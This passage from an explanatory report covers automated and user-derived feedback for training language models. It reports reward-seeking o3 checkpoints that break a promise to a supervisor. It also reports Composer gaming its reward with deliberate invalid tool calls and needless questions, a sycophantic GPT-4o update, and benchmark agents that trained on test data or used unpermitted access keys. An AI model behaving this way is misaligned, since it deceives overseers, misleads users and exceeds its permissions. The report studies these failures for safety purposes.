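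The type of feedback may matter too. A critique of almost any story contains advice that applies to other stories, whereas a bare verdict on a pair the policy already orders correctly adds very little. Choosing carefully what to label is therefore likely to help most when each label carries little information. Ye and Benton also picked from about 100 responses that the policy had already written, so their selection rules could not provide the main benefit of an exploration bonus, which is to bring in responses the policy would otherwise rarely write.

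A direct test would apply the same selection rules to proxies fine-tuned on thousands of critiques. Until then, a company can safely use uncertainty to choose labels for training, but it should measure the labeller's accuracy on a separate random sample, because a sample of hard cases would make the labeller look worse than it is.

### A policy that learns to please its grader

Even with better labels, a policy may earn high scores by working out what the grader will reward and doing that, rather than by doing what developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The two strategies look the same whenever the grader rewards the right behaviour, so to tell them apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader.

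They took checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other on documents saying the reverse. Putting these claims in a prompt might not have worked, because a capable model could disbelieve them or recognise a test.

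Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often they broke it:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78 as training went on. The late checkpoint broke the promise at close to the 87% rate even before reading any documents, so the first set did not make it dishonest. The second set made it keep its promises, apparently because it now expected honesty to earn a reward. These checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

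More accurate labels would not necessarily help. If the grader is wrong, a policy that follows the grader scores higher than one that follows the developers' intentions. If the grader is right, both policies give the same answer and get the same score, so training does not favor the honest one. The difference may appear only when the grader is absent or the policy infers that the grader's preferences have changed. Højmark and colleagues also warn that a reward-seeking policy may do well on alignment tests for the same reason.

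More varied prompts improve coverage but could make this worse. Working out what the grader rewards is useful on every kind of task, whereas a skill such as writing good summaries is useful on only a few. *Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help researchers test arguments like this one.

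The effect may not be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on published Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. The o3 results also come from reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, and nobody has yet shown the same trend in a loop that trains only on preferences between ordinary chat responses.

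Adding an automatic monitor to catch cheating brings back the original difficulty, because the policy can learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) propose storing what the policy learns from flagged responses in a separate set of weights, which developers delete after training. In their experiments, deleting these weights also removed some kinds of cheating that the monitor had never detected, while the policy still learned the intended task. They tested this only with small models and simple monitors.

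## Can user behaviour replace hired annotators?

A company may not need to hire or build a grader if its customers' actions show which responses were good. A programmer who accepts a suggested line of code, or deletes it a minute later, has judged it without being asked. These judgements cost almost nothing to collect, and they apply to the version of the model currently in use. The best-documented attempt to train on them comes from Cursor, a code editor with its own AI models. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026) and has since renamed the editor Grok Build (Ehsan, 2026).

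### From an action to a reward

Software has to turn each action into a number, and most actions have more than one explanation.

| What the user does | Usual reading | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a code suggestion | Good | The user plans to rewrite most of it |
| Leaves the model's edit in the code | Good | Nobody has checked the edit yet |
| Asks for something different | Bad | The user has changed their mind about the goal |
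| Sends another message | Unclear | The user may be correcting the response or moving on to the next step |
| Taps a thumbs-up or a heart | Good | The user is saying goodbye, or enjoyed the flattery |

*UPSHIFT* (2026), which describes a method for steering a model towards one user's preferences, states the assumption behind learning from follow-up messages. After a user corrects a response, the next response should on average satisfy that user more than the one before. Any single conversation can easily be an exception, because the model may misunderstand the correction or the user may want something new.

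Users also normally see only one response, so a thumbs-up doesn't show that it was better than another answer to the same prompt. To test how much the missing comparison matters, Han and colleagues took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, discarded one response from each pair at random, and labelled the remaining one 1 if annotators had preferred it and 0 if they hadn't. A reward model trained on these single labels was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred response than one trained on full pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. But the labels came from annotators who had compared two responses, so the test leaves out the noise in real users' reactions and their tendency to react only to certain kinds of response.

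A single response is harder to use for reinforcement learning. GRPO would learn nothing from a group of one, because the response's score would always equal the group's average. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies some of Cursor's training infrastructure, explains that a simulation allows 16 or 128 attempts at the same task, while a live user supplies one. Suppose users keep 90% of edits on easy requests and 30% on hard ones. With no other attempts to compare it to, a kept edit on an easy request is weak evidence that the policy did well. Training can get around this by averaging over requests, but it needs a lot of them.

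The number of responses needed to detect an improvement depends on how common the signal is. Meta showed each version of its assistant to users on at least a million prompts, but the 9.7% rise in heart reactions still had a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 18.7%. Hearts are so rare that, by a standard rule of thumb, reliably detecting a rise of that size takes about 1.7 million responses per version. If users kept 80% of a model's code edits, reliably detecting a 2% relative rise would take about 10,000 edits per version. A common action can therefore be more useful than a rare one, even if the rare one reflects stronger feelings.

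Users choose what to ask, which keeps the prompts up to date but biases them. People tend to request what they think the model can do, and those who give up on it provide no more feedback. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Cursor's Composer 2 model, says in the same interview that a model has to be good before live training can begin, because users would abandon a bad one.

### Accepted and rejected code suggestions

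Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) reports that it handles over 400 million requests a day. The number of requests it receives in about five minutes matches the number of comparisons Meta collected for all of Llama 2, although many requests produce no suggestion and so no judgement.

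The main problem was that Tab interrupted people with suggestions they didn't want. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, had dealt with this by training a small separate model to filter out weak suggestions. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to stay silent when it had little chance of being right. To illustrate, suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the chance $p$ that the user will accept it is above 25%. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The expected reward for showing the suggestion is

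$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is +0.15 at a 40% chance of acceptance and −0.15 at 10%, so showing it is better than silence only in the first case. Tab doesn't need to output an estimate of $p$, because a policy that maximises this reward will behave as if it had one. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code.

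Tab then learns by policy gradient, the basic method behind PPO and GRPO:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s,\; a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is what Tab does, and $R$ is the reward. Each update makes an action more likely if its reward was positive and less likely if it was negative. The formula needs strictly on-policy data, so after each update Cursor has to give users the new version and wait for their reactions. In 2025, this took 1.5 to 2 hours.

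The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the measured benefit was mostly fewer interruptions. For example, if the old model had shown 100 suggestions and users had accepted 30, the new one would show 79 and users would again accept about 30, but they would reject 49 instead of 70.

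For judging code suggestions, user behaviour is probably better than any annotations Cursor could buy. A hired annotator could judge whether a suggestion was sensible code, but couldn't know what the programmer was about to type.

### A new checkpoint every five hours

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code at a user's request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor trains it on live use:

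1. The editor records how people respond to the current checkpoint, over billions of tokens of interaction.
2. Software converts those responses into rewards.
3. The trainer updates all the model's weights.
4. The new version runs through a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, to check that it hasn't become much worse at anything.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it to users.

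The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. Most of Composer's training still takes place in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues say these environments imitate a computer well but a user badly, and live training removes the need to imitate either. Another reason to use real conditions, according to Cassano, is that models can sometimes tell when an environment is fake and try tricks there that they don't use in production.

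Although five hours pass between versions, this is close to strictly online training. Cassano describes very large updates on fully on-policy data, with processors standing idle while new data comes in. It isn't clear that Cursor needs a cycle this fast. Lanchantin and colleagues found that refreshing the generator every ten steps usually worked almost as well as refreshing it every step. Jackson and colleagues argue that older data would make over-optimisation more likely, but they don't report a comparison with a slower cycle.

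They do report an A/B test of Composer 1.5 among people using Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

The improvements are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error or starting rates. Shorter waits might also have reduced complaints on their own. The first two measures look much like the signals that Cursor trains on, so a policy that had learned to exploit those signals might improve on both. Cassano declined to describe the reward signal when asked. The first measure is also a share of the edits the agent makes, so an agent can raise it by avoiding difficult edits.

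### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer learned at one point to avoid difficult edits. Earlier, it had learned a cruder way to avoid negative rewards, which was to deliberately make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Agents call tools to do things such as read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call, so these failures were never penalised.

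Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of completing a task. An honest attempt then has an expected reward of −0.4, while a broken call removes the example from training, effectively giving it a reward of 0. Discarded examples can't directly make broken calls more likely, but each punished failure lowers the probability of an honest attempt, and some of that probability can move to broken calls. Cursor fixed this by keeping the discarded examples and counting them as failures. With the numbers above, a broken call would then earn −1, which is worse than the −0.4 expected from an honest attempt.

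The second trick Composer learned was to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking another question worse than making a risky edit. Without a change, the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Engineers noticed the fall in their monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the edit rate. They have not published the new formula.

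Both tricks exploited a way to score zero. Cursor had deliberately let Tab score zero by suggesting nothing, because an unwanted suggestion is worse than none, but Composer's users have asked for work, so doing nothing is a failure. In Meta's social chat, users' reactions were biased the other way, against useful questions. User behaviour can favour too many questions or too few, depending on how engineers convert it into a reward.

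Jackson and colleagues argue that live training has a built-in defence against cheating. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users with work to do will notice that something is wrong, so each attempt to cheat becomes a kind of bug report. Users would notice both of Composer's tricks, since a broken tool call or a string of needless questions leaves them without working code. The defence is much weaker when users like the result of the cheating.

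### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model praised almost any idea, however impractical or harmful, according to VentureBeat (2025). It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

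The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI still considers these ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Meta's experiment with heart reactions shows how an extra reward can weaken an existing one. At the stronger setting, adding hearts cut helpfulness's share of the total weight from 70% to 54%, even though its own weight stayed the same.

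The update that introduced the thumbs data also added fresher training data and changed how the model used its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the sycophancy. The episode is good evidence that ratings can contribute to sycophancy, but not of how much they contributed in this case.

OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on the same kind of signal. Its A/B tests measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Its other tests also looked good, but none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the users' approval and released the update.

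The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see problems with the model's behaviour, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. It began restoring the old version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Its fuller account, published on 2 May, set out changes to how it approves a release:

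- Problems with personality, reliability or deception can now block a launch, even when the A/B tests look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the process.
- The opinions of people who try the model by hand count for more.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.

OpenAI put most of the new safeguards at the release stage, where staff can overrule users' preferences. It did not announce that it would stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

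### Visible results and delayed consequences

User behaviour is most trustworthy when people can see the result quickly and have their own reasons to care about it. A Tab suggestion is short enough to check at a glance, and anyone who accepts a bad one has to fix it. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. But even with code, people can judge only what they notice. An edit with a hidden security flaw may stay in a program for years, and a system that rewards edits for lasting would reward that one too.

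Users react to advice before they see its consequences. Someone who asks whether to leave a job can rate the answer today but may not know for a year whether it was sound, so the rating mostly measures how the answer felt. OpenAI said one of the main lessons of the GPT-4o episode was that people increasingly sought deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus when the company designed its checks.

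Companionship has a similar problem. When Meta trained its assistant to earn more hearts, the largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of responses that a user hearted on their first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But people can return to a product that isn't good for them, as the trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests. Han and colleagues also warn that retention is much harder to predict from a model's responses than an immediate reaction is, which makes long-term satisfaction harder to reward. They suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, but haven't tested this.

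Long tasks weaken the signal even when the user can judge the result well. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect agents to work for hours before anyone checks on them, so feedback will be rarer but will concern a complete outcome. If a task takes eight hours, a five-hour cycle ends before the user has seen anything, so Cassano expects that Cursor will have to lengthen the cycle again. A single verdict on eight hours of work also does little to show which step went wrong. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026) gives the example of an agent that calls a nonexistent tool, recovers, and then makes hundreds of valid calls, so the mistake barely affects the final reward.

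For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a more precise kind of feedback. It inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and calculates the model's output probabilities with the hint in view. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards these, for that message only. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) also has a model teach itself from extra context, but takes that context from users' follow-up messages. The method needs no reward model or preference labels. Training on WildChat conversations improved results on standard tests of alignment and instruction-following without harming other abilities. A complaint such as "I asked for a table" contains more information than a thumbs-down, much as an expert's critique taught Ye and Benton's proxies more than a bare score. However, a model that learns from complaints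 may learn to flatter if users complain about unwelcome truths.

Companies can also learn from users' reactions without turning them into rewards. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, describes how Cursor sorts thumbs ratings and written comments into types of weakness, then uses them to build tests and harder training tasks. Cursor's engineers also add to this list the faults they notice in their daily work. This is slower than training directly on reactions, but engineers can catch a misleading thumbs-up before it affects the model.

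### Consent and privacy

Unlike annotators, who are paid for their choices and know that a company will use them for training, users may not know that the model in front of them is one of several versions released that day, or that deleting a line of code will help to train the next one. Han and colleagues relied on Meta's terms of service and analysed conversations with identifying details removed.

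Code can be harder to anonymise, because it may be a company's secret. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, Cursor doesn't train on customers' data if they turn on Privacy Mode. If they turn it off, Cursor may store their code, prompts and editing actions and train models on them. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies, recorded the same wording on 9 September 2026, almost four weeks after SpaceX completed the purchase. Zed, a rival editor, promises in its terms to train on customers' data only if they explicitly opt in.

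A written policy also depends on the company's control over where data goes. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that Cursor's engineers discovered a potential problem in the weeks before the August launch of Grok Bot, a personal AI agent that Cursor was developing for SpaceX. The report concerns Grok Bot, not the live training of Composer, but any system that continuously moves customers' work into a training pipeline carries a similar risk.

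Businesses with sensitive code are probably the most likely to turn on Privacy Mode, so their kind of work may be the least represented in Cursor's live training data. Hired annotators could fill part of that gap by working on similar invented projects.

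## What would automatic collection change in a training pipeline?

Suppose a company replaces its weekly batches of human comparisons with an automatic labeller, such as an AI judge, a regularly updated reward model or a stream of user reactions. Each training round would get shorter, but by much less than the labeller's speed suggests.

### How many rounds fit into 90 days

Suppose a company's annotators need 7 days to label a batch, and training and evaluation take 2 days each. A round then lasts 11 days, and about 8 rounds fit into 90 days. If an automatic labeller does the same job in a quarter of a day, a round lasts 4.25 days and about 21 fit. Labelling is 28 times faster, but rounds are only 2.6 times as frequent because training and evaluation take as long as before.

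Computer designers know this pattern as Amdahl's law. If labelling takes up a fraction $f$ of the round and becomes $k$ times faster, the whole round speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

Here $f$ is 7/11 and $k$ is 28, which gives a factor of 2.6. Instant labelling would raise it only to 2.75, so an even faster labeller would help this company very little.

The result depends heavily on how the company evaluates its models. The second row of the table replaces the 2 days of tests with a seven-day trial on live users, like Meta's:

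| Evaluation | Round with annotators | Round with automatic labels | Rounds in 90 days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days of offline tests | 11 days | 4.25 days | 8, rising to 21 | 2.6 times |
| 7-day live test | 16 days | 9.25 days | 6, rising to 10 | 1.7 times |

Evaluation, including the live test, takes up three-quarters of the automated round. Managers who want to go faster will look for ways to shorten the evaluation, even though a live test exposed the problem with Meta's version 12.

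The Decoder reports that software development at Anthropic has already run into a similar limit, with human code review becoming the new bottleneck as Claude took over more of the coding. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, calculates that faster coding can at most double researchers' output if everything else they need to do takes half their time.

The experiments with *BPO* and with DPO's implicit rewards suggest that extra rounds also bring diminishing returns. The company might do better to run its usual 8 rounds in 34 days instead of 88 and spend the 54 days saved on evaluation.

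The flexibility of automatic collection may be worth more than its speed. A team with an automatic labeller doesn't have to reserve specialists weeks ahead, so it can wait for a better checkpoint before collecting data. If the team discovers that its instructions led the labeller to favour longer responses, it can rewrite them and relabel all the stored responses overnight, whereas correcting human labels means paying for them again. The team can also label one batch under two versions of the instructions, train a policy on each set of labels, and choose the policy it prefers.

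### Where the human work goes

Annotators fill gaps in the instructions by using common sense and asking questions. An AI judge also fills them, but usually the same way every time, and its output doesn't show where it guessed. If a judge misreads a rule, the mistake affects every label that depends on that rule, whereas if 5 of 100 annotators misread it, the mistake affects about 5% of the labels and the other annotators' choices mostly outweigh it.

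The judge's instructions therefore need testing, as software does. Developers could label a few hundred pairs themselves, including awkward cases, and rerun the judge on them whenever anyone changes its instructions or underlying model. This labeling takes more expertise than comparing ordinary responses, because someone first has to decide the right answer in each awkward case. People then express their preferences mainly through the specification, which is the company's statement of how the model should behave.

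Automatic collection also needs a new source of prompts. Meta's annotators wrote their own prompts for Llama 2, so removing the annotators would also have removed the supply of new prompts. A company with a popular product can sample prompts from its traffic. Anyone else has to write prompts or have a model generate them, and generated prompts may leave out the requests that the model's developers haven't thought of.

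People would still have to audit the labels, which can take longer than it seems. Suppose auditors check 200 random pairs in every round and usually agree with the judge on 80% of them. The margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, so they would probably notice a fall to 70% but could easily miss a fall to 77%. *Cheems*'s annotators took 12 minutes for each set of responses. At that rate, one audit would take 40 hours, and auditing all 21 rounds would take 840 hours, or more than one and a half full-time jobs over the 90 days.

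A single auditor would need a working week to check labels that the judge produced in six hours. The company could split each audit among ten people and finish in half a day, or let training continue during the audit and accept that it will discover any bad batch a round late. If training continues, the company should keep the previous checkpoint, since Ye and Benton found the damage from over-optimisation hard to reverse.

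Release decisions would become more frequent too. A team that used to spend a day discussing each of 8 checkpoints can't easily do so for 21. It could reasonably use automatic tests to approve checkpoints for generating the next batch of responses, and keep human approval for the few checkpoints that reach users. But the tests then need a limit on how far the policy may move between human reviews, because small, acceptable changes can add up to a large one.

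### What people notice when they read

Developers also read the model's outputs when they check the annotators' weekly batch of labels, and they may notice faults that no test measures. Automatic collection removes this reason to read the outputs, so developers are likely to stop unless somebody makes reading them a separate task.

Suppose the instructions tell the judge to prefer responses that admit uncertainty when the evidence is weak. The judge gives credit for any phrase such as "I could be wrong", so after several rounds the policy adds one even when it gives the boiling point of water, and its scores rise. A reward model trained on the judge's labels learns the same mistake and also scores these responses highly. The team's charts would show the problem only if someone were already counting these phrases, but a person who read 20 responses would probably notice it within minutes.

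In this example the written rule is sensible and the judge appears to follow it, so only someone who compares the rule with the policy's behaviour would see the fault. Buyers of human labels do part of this comparison when they review early batches for misunderstood instructions. An automated pipeline could keep this check by showing a random sample of chosen and rejected responses to a reader who hasn't seen the instructions, and asking them to list what the labeller seems to prefer. If the list includes "apologises a lot" and the instructions don't, the team has found something to fix.

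Having people read the samples doesn't guarantee that they will catch problems. In Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 experiments, annotators preferred summaries copied from the source text. In the run with the reversed reward, raters kept following their instructions while the people who could have stopped it were asleep. A human reader is a useful safeguard only if they can question the instructions and pause training.

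### Teachers that supervise every word

Many of the leading 2026 recipes already get fresh supervision automatically, although they don't get it from preference pairs. Interconnects describes a method called multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which Xiaomi introduced with its MiMo-V2-Flash model in January. It has three steps:

1. Train a separate specialist, or teacher, for each domain, such as maths, coding or search. Each one goes through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning.
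2. Have the general model, or student, write its own responses to prompts from all the domains.
3. Send each response to the relevant teacher, and train the student to match that teacher's probabilities at every token.

The student minimises the reverse KL divergence from the teacher, which for a prompt $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{student}}}\left[\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

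where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Suppose the student writes a token to which it gave a probability of 50%, and the teacher would have given it 5%. The term for that token is log 10 = 2.3, so training makes the token less likely. If the student gave a token 20% and the teacher 40%, the term is −0.7 and training makes it more likely. A response of 500 tokens gets 500 such corrections, whereas a preference label gives a single verdict on two whole responses.

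The current student generates the responses, so this is online training in the sense used for DPO and GRPO. It also needs little new software, since Timbers describes it as an ordinary reinforcement learning setup with some changes to the part that updates the weights.

DeepSeek and NVIDIA have since used the method to train DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, with more than ten teachers each. It became popular partly because, when one model is trained on maths, code and agent tasks in a single run, improving one ability eventually starts to weaken another. Separate teams can also build the specialists in parallel. But several strong 2026 models do without it. Microsoft combined three specialists into MAI-Thinking-1 by fine-tuning on their written solutions, and Kimi K2.5's developers don't mention the method.

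Teachers can go out of date much as reward models do. NVIDIA's developers found that a student learned poorly from teachers whose training differed substantially from its own. They suggest that the student's responses were unlike what those teachers normally write, which made the teachers' probabilities less reliable. The mismatch arose because NVIDIA was developing the teachers and the student at the same time. On Interconnects, Timbers recalls a paper that recommends starting with an early checkpoint of each teacher and moving to later ones as the student catches up.

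Distillation doesn't create new information about what people like. A teacher model for maths can learn from an answer key, but one for conversation or creative writing has to learn from comparisons, an AI judge or users' reactions. The developers could instead add a final stage of reinforcement learning with a preference reward. Either way, the pipeline still needs human judgement at some stage, and the methods for automating it have the same weaknesses as before.

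If preferences enter through a conversation teacher, annotators or judges compare that teacher's responses rather than those of the student that users meet. The team can then run preference rounds for the conversation teacher without retraining the other specialists. The comparisons are fresh for that teacher but may not be for the student. The student might, for example, bring terse habits learned from the coding teacher into conversations about grief. Nobody comparing the conversation teacher's answers would have seen such a response, so developers would still need people to read what the finished student writes.

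### Can AI agents run the remaining work?

Once labelling is automatic, much of the remaining work in a round is software work, such as preparing data, starting training runs, finding out why some fail and comparing checkpoints. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can do this work alone. An agent gets a base model, a target benchmark and 10 hours on one H100, a processor widely used to train AI models. It has to find or generate data, choose a method and train the model to score as high as possible on the benchmark.

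In the first results, from March, the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the base models' developers had trained to follow instructions. *TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, reports scores for newer agents on one of the base models, Qwen3-4B. The table shows the average over all seven tasks and the scores on three of them.

| Trained by | Average | Arena-Hard (chat) | BFCL (calling tools) | GSM8K (school maths) |
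|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base model) | 4.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, using Codex | 36.5 | 13.6 | 93.5 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, using Claude Code | 30.8 | 37.2 | 47.0 | 51.5 |
| The model's developers (official version) | 44.8 | 49.2 | 84.0 | 82.2 |

On average, GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 79% of the gap between the base model and the official version, but it closed only 27% on Arena-Hard, the chat benchmark. It beat the official version at tool calling, where a program can check the answer. Opus 4.8 had a lower average but closed 75% of the gap on Arena-Hard, so not every agent is as weak at chat. Still, neither agent matched the official version at chat, which is the closest of these tasks to preference training.

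The comparison is unfair to both sides. The agents had far less time and computing power than a company would use, but they could train for one benchmark at a time, while the official model has to handle many kinds of tasks. The scores will probably rise as agents improve, and researchers are also building better tools for them. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes one system that keeps a shared record of which data worked, and another that uses diagnostic reports to decide what data to generate next. RSI-Dojo itself generates practice tasks so that a model can learn post-training directly.

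*PostTrainBench* also gives agents a target, whereas choosing the target is a large part of the work in a preference round. Even with a clear target, *PostTrainBench* reports that some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training their own, or generating data with access keys they had found and weren't permitted to use. In a company's pipeline, an agent that both runs the training and reports the results could do similar things, so it shouldn't control the test set or the audit.

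Reports from AI laboratories seem to disagree about how much of the work AI already does. Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports for Reuters that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from about 1% in early 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report on a new model, states that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer them or contribute.

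These figures don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic counts work that Claude leads under supervision, and says that Claude is not fully autonomous in any part of the work it measured. Google's figure implies that about 12% of code changes needed no human steering or contribution. The same project could count as led by AI under Anthropic's measure and as needing a human under Google's. The figures also cover different activities, since research includes deciding what to try, while a code change may be a routine correction. Neither figure covers preference training separately.

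Google DeepMind's statements have also shifted. In October it reported no significant acceleration in its AI progress, but in late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the remaining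 evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is a better guide to how fast agents will take over the software work in a preference round than to whether they can judge the round's results.

In an experiment at Anthropic, Claude's choice of the next step at difficult points in real research sessions matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Deciding whether to respond to a disappointing round with new instructions, new prompts or a return to an older checkpoint is a similar choice. If the trend has continued, agents could soon recommend what to do after each round, and may already do so at some laboratories.

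People won't be able to read most of what such agents do. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time. It screened each action before the agent carried it out, and Soni reports that the system blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions. The blocked actions alone, over 21,000 in a month, are too many for a small team to investigate one by one.

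Agents could therefore run most of the mechanical work in a preference round today, with engineers stepping in when something breaks. It would be unwise to let the same agents write the instructions, choose the audit sample and approve the release, because a mistake in the target would pass every check.

### Who gains?

Automatic collection should spare small teams the expense and awkwardness of buying human rankings. A contract for roughly 37,000 human rankings costs about $500,000. Labeling 37,000 comparisons with GPT-4 would cost about $4,400 at the 12 cents per label that Singhal and colleagues paid in 2024. A small team could also refresh its data whenever its model changes, without waiting for a vendor.

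But a small team may be limited more by how much work it can organise than by labels. Lambert says on Interconnects that Olmo 3's post-training was close to the limit of what the Allen Institute for AI could organise, and that its recipe was simple partly for that reason. A company with hundreds of researchers can give each specialist teacher its own team, while a small laboratory has to build them one after another or settle for fewer. Timbers has often seen recipes fail because their developers changed too much at once. Agents could help if they become reliable enough to train a specialist each, although a small team would still have to pay for the computing power.

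Large companies with popular products have advantages that an AI judge can't supply. They see what people are currently asking, so they can keep their training prompts up to date, and they can test two versions of a model on real users. Many also hold years of private human comparisons, which become more valuable for checking automatic labels once their competitors stop collecting any. A small team that buys its judge from one of these companies will train its model on the same preferences as every other customer, and will have little independent evidence of where those preferences differ from people's.

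Nobody has measured how automatic collection affects competition, so both sides of this argument rest on reasoning. Automatic collection will probably narrow the gap between larger and smaller companies in ordinary assistant quality, where a strong judge is good enough and anyone can buy one. The larger companies are likely to keep their lead where preferences change quickly or where only users can tell whether a response worked. A small team with access to experts could still do well in a narrow field. For example, a group of doctors building a medical assistant could use cheap automatic labels for most of its training and spend its own time writing the instructions and auditing difficult cases. A much larger company might have to pay outside specialists to do that work.
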